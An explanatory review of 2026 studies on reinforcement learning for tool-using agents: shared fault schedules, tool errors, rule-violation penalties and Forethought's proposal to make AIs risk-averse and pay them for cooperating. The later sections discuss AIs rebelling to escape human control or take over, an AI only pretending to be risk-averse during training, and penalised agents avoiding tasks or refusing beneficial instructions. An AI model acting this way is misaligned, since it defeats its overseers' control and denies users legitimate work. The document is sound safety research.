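A tool outage can make a good attempt look worse than a poor one that happened to have working tools. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much of the difference between attempts comes from such luck. In the experiments, an agent uses thirteen tools in a simulated back office to handle customer requests, such as cancelling an order. In the main test, eligible tool calls go wrong 25% of the time. Some faults disappear on a retry, some last for the rest of the episode, and others return outdated or incomplete data.

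A fault schedule fixes which events go wrong during an attempt. By the law of total variance, the variance of the reward on one task has two parts:

- The environment part is the variance, across schedules, of the agent's average reward under each schedule.
- The policy part is the variance that remains when the schedule is fixed, averaged over schedules.

The luck share is the environment part of the variance divided by the total variance. Suppose an outage occurs in a quarter of schedules, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time without one and 30% of the time with one. Its overall success rate is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The environment part is 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.0675, which gives a luck share of 36%.

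Sakib estimated the luck share by running the agent eight times under each of eight schedules on 16 tasks. The share was 33% to 38% before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. The policy part does not reflect skill alone, because it includes cases where an agent survives a fault on one attempt but not on another.

### Attempts that share the same faults

Sakib's remedy is to give all attempts in a group the same fault schedule and to draw a new schedule for the next group. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers. Attempts can make different calls in a different sequence, so the schedule attaches each fault to an event, such as the second request for a particular order, instead of to a call number, such as the third call. Two attempts that make the same request then get the same fault, although its consequences can differ if their earlier actions differed.

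The variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards is twice the total variance if each attempt has its own schedule of tool failures, but only twice the policy part if they share one. In the outage example, sharing a schedule reduces this variance from 0.375 to 0.24. The 36% reduction equals the share of the total variance that comes from luck.

Grading errors show the benefit most clearly. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but the grader wrongly fails each one with probability 0.1. The group contains a false contrast if the grader fails some attempts but not all of them, which has probability

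1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ ≈ 57%

If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct attempts, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the failed attempt an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven +0.35 each, so training discourages a correct attempt. If the attempts share the grading error, the grader fails all of them or none, and every advantage is zero. In Sakib's training runs, correct attempts received different rewards in 55.8% of all-correct groups with separate errors and in none of those with shared errors.

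### When sharing adds noise

Fairer comparisons within a group do not guarantee steadier learning. In the running example with four attempts at each action and c = 14, suppose the risky attempts all succeed or all fail together. Their total advantage before division is +4 in 90% of groups and −36 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 12. If the risky attempts instead succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is 6, because a success often partly offsets a failure.

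Sakib gives a similar counterexample with a bandit, a task with a single choice. The agent picks each of two actions half the time. One always succeeds and the other always fails, but the grader marks a success as a failure 10% of the time. In groups of eight attempts, applying the same grading error to the whole group lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450. But it raises the variance of the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the training update, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. A shared error removes everything the agent could learn from a group, while separate errors usually leave most of it.

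For grading errors of this kind, Sakib derives an exact condition. Let Sᵢ be the change to the network that would make attempt i more likely, S̄ the group's average of these changes, G the number of attempts, and g the group's gradient with correct grades and no division by the standard deviation. Sharing lowers the gradient's variance exactly when

E[ |g|² ] < E[ Σ |Sᵢ − S̄|² ] / G²

where the sum runs over the attempts that truly succeeded. In the bandit, every success calls for the same change, so the group's gradient is large and losing it matters. Attempts by a language model contain many different choices, and their changes can point in many directions and partly cancel. If those directions are all perpendicular and the changes equally large, sharing reduces the variance whenever at least two attempts succeed.

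### Whether shared faults help in practice

Sakib trained a model with 2 billion parameters for 100 steps, each with 24 groups of eight attempts. There were three pairs of training runs for each kind of noise. The table shows the final success rates on test tasks with tool faults:

| Pair of runs | Shared faults | Separate faults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4% | 61.4% | +4.0 points |
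| 2 | 64.1% | 63.1% | +1.0 |
| 3 | 71.0% | 60.8% | +10.2 |
| Average | 66.8% | 61.8% | +5.1 |

Two reference runs trained without faults averaged 56.4% on the same test. Training with separate faults therefore added about as much to the score as sharing them did.

The 5.1-point gain is weak evidence. Two thirds of it comes from the third pair, and all three differences would be positive about one time in eight even if sharing had no effect. Sakib had also preregistered a stricter criterion, but after completing one pilot run that is included in the results. It required the average success rate over the course of training to be at least 3 points higher with shared faults, and higher in every pair. The average gain was 3.7 points, but the second pair did 0.2 points worse with shared faults, so the result missed the criterion. With grading errors instead of tool faults, the gain was only 0.3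 points (95% interval −2.9 to +3.3), which also missed the criterion.

Sharing reduced gradient variance more consistently than it improved learning. Sakib measured gradients in eight saved versions of the agent, and sharing lowered their variance in every one, by 40% to 63% for tool faults and 21% to 30% for grading errors. One possible reason that learning did not improve as reliably is that shared faults often make every attempt in a group succeed or every attempt fail, and the agent learns nothing from a group whose attempts all receive the same reward. Rewards were identical within 52% to 54% of groups with shared tool faults, compared with about 13% of groups with separate faults.

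The method also requires control over the randomness. A trainer can repeat an outage in a simulator but can't repeat one that happens to a live booking service.

### Tool errors during training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how many random errors group-relative training can tolerate. Their 3-billion-parameter agent plans trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants, and a plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement. During training, any tool call could return a message that the tool was unavailable. The final test had no such errors.

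| Chance of an error per call | Attempts with at least one error in 9 calls | Result in the error-free test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 48.2% success with the same reward |
| Up to 5% | Up to 37% | Only slight changes in success |
| 10% | 61% | Clearly lower success and worse scores on every measure |

The middle column assumes nine calls per attempt, about the average in the successful examples the agent first learned from. Even a low error rate per call can therefore affect most attempts. At a 10% error rate, training was also slower and less stable. Wu and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the agent from completing enough good plans to learn from.

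This result is compatible with the benefit of faults in Sakib's experiment, because the two studies tested their agents under different conditions. An agent that has learned to recover from errors can show that skill only if the test contains errors. Wu and colleagues' error message may also have been misleading, because it described the tool as unavailable when calls were failing at random and a retry would usually have worked.

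### Penalties for breaking rules

If every attempt at a task fails, every advantage is zero. At a success rate of 10%, this happens in 43% of groups of eight attempts. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses penalties to distinguish between these failed attempts. Li and Shi also want agents to follow rules that don't affect success, such as not calling customers outside business hours.

In one method, a program checks each action against fixed rules. An action that breaks a rule receives a penalty, and a required step, such as reading a file before overwriting it, receives a credit. The agent still earns a reward for completing the task, which the algorithm scales separately from the penalties and credits. Training includes a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour, and the penalties and credits fade out once the agent follows the rules.

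Li and Shi tested penalties for destructive commands on TerminalBench, where agents work through a computer's command line. The table shows averages over five runs of a model with 4 billion parameters:

| | With penalties | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

The agent clearly did not avoid violations by doing less. The difference in success is well within the variation between runs, but because success rates are so low, we can infer little about how much penalties would reduce a more capable agent's success. In simpler simulated tasks, where agents succeeded often, the full method cut violations to nearly zero and success stayed high.

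### Why a penalty alone leads to inaction

In a separate experiment, Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One version received a penalty for each step that produced an error and no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs.

If the reward consists only of penalties, the highest possible return is zero. An agent that does nothing always gets that return, and any attempt risks a penalty, so inaction is the best policy.

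A reward for success removes the problem only if it outweighs the expected penalties. Suppose the agent in the running example can take the risky action or do nothing for a reward of 0. For a skilled agent, the risky action is better than doing nothing as long as c is below 54. But if the agent is unskilled and succeeds only 10% of the time, its average return from the risky action is 0.1 × 6 − 0.9c, which is positive only if c is below 0.67. A penalty that barely lowers a skilled agent's average return can therefore stop an unskilled agent from trying, as happened with the walking robot that stood still.

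The effect of the penalty also depends on what it penalizes. Suppose a task needs ten successful tool calls, and each call fails by chance 10% of the time but can be repeated freely. A penalty of 1 for every failed call subtracts more than 1 per task on average, however well the agent chooses its calls. If completing the task gives a reward of 1, even an agent that always completes it would get a higher average total by making no calls. The penalty also adds random variation to comparisons between attempts.

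A penalty for overwriting a file without reading it first depends on what the agent does, not on how chance events turn out. An agent that acts the same way in the same situation therefore receives the same penalty each time. It can avoid the penalty completely by reading the file first, and can still finish the task.

Li and Shi therefore recommend penalizing specific acts that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent that is still learning cannot reliably predict which steps will produce the errors seen in the Lean experiment, so in this respect they resemble unlucky results, even though they were not random. Adding a credit for progress to the same penalty rescued only one of three runs.

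Penalizing specific acts can still lead an agent to avoid a task if that is easier than doing it properly. In a simulated airline service desk, general rules such as confirming before a risky tool call led the agent to stop making those calls. Rules based on the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect, but they did no better than training on success alone.

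Errors in detecting violations can make the penalty partly random again. In a customer-service test, Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with a language model that caught every violation but had a false-positive rate of about 6%. The agent finished training with 0.94 violations per episode and no successes, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success with the program. They attribute the worse results to the false positives, although the success rate with the program varied widely across three runs.

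### The proposal for risk-averse AIs

Some methods make language models risk-averse about their training reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes applying CVaR to reduce rare harmful outputs. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes making AIs risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case they develop goals their developers did not intend.

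Such an AI might try to escape human control if it has nothing to lose. Forethought, a research organization, suggests paying AIs for cooperating and letting them spend the money on their own goals, within limits. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it to cooperate, while a risk-averse AI could settle for far less.

The proposal uses exponential utility, as in the section on self-driving cars. An AI with wealth w, in dollars, has a utility of

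u(w) = 1 − e^(−bw)

with b = 0.01 in the main example. This AI values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38, so it would rather have $40 for certain. Its utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars.

Suppose rebellion succeeds with probability p and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive its payment with probability q. It prefers to cooperate if the payment is above

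−(1/b) ln(1 − p/q)

With p = 0.5, the required payments are:

| Chance of receiving the payment, q | b = 0.01 | b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 51% | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 50.1% | $622 | $6.2 million |
| 50% or less | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $393 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum, partly to allow for errors in these estimates. In return, AIs could reveal unintended goals or do safety research. They could still gamble with a client's money if their pay rewarded risk-taking, as traders' bonuses do.

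More risk aversion is not always better. An AI with a much higher b would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

### Objections to the proposal

The main limitation, as the table shows, is that no payment works unless the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. A sufficiently powerful AI may be almost certain of success. Forethought replies that earlier, weaker AIs will be less confident and could help researchers make later ones safe. If that work does not succeed in time, the payments may only postpone a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed.

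AIs also have reason to doubt offers of payment, because developers control most of what an AI sees and people may make fake offers. Forethought suggests public commitments and a long record of actually paying. Small payments would make such a record affordable.

Extreme aversion to losses is also a problem. With b = 0.01, a one-in-100-million risk of losing $2,000 outweighs any possible gain. If the AI is equally averse to losses in human welfare, it might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk, or take drastic action to prevent a disaster. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

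The hardest objection to test is that an AI might only pretend to be risk-averse during training. Forethought accepts that this could happen but argues that risk aversion is relatively easy to instil, because trainers can calculate exactly which of two gambles is the right choice, whereas it is often hard to judge whether an AI has followed a complex instruction. The AI's other goals can also be wrong, as long as the way it pursues them makes it cautious about resources.

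### Evidence from training

Nobody can safely train an AI by offering it a real chance to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then tested it at much higher ones. Forethought describes the transfer as substantial but imperfect.

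Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a more general approach. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and gave it to one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond as the first would in open-ended situations, such as dividing a research budget. They tested the results on choices such as this one:

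| Option | Loss of $70,000 | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 14% chance | Gain of $28,000 | $14,280 |
| Ambitious | 22% chance | Gain of $890,000 | $678,800 |

An AI with b = 0.01 picks the cautious option because, at these stakes, almost nothing matters except the chance of a loss.

The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as the described character would, but the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the order reversed. The best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original questions, while the Gemma models had no such advantage. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious when a gamble was only slightly worth taking. Training unintentionally increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

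These studies show that training can change the choices models make in hypothetical gambles. They are weaker evidence about what a capable AI would do with a real opportunity to seize power. Elliott Thornley wrote or co-wrote all three works, so the studies are also not independent of the proposal.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk aversion in models without such training by their risk premium, the share of a gamble's average payoff that a model gives up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT 5.6 Sol's from zero to about 8%. An AI with b = 0.01 would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at $69, a premium of more than 99.999%. Even with b = 0.000001, the premium would be 93%.
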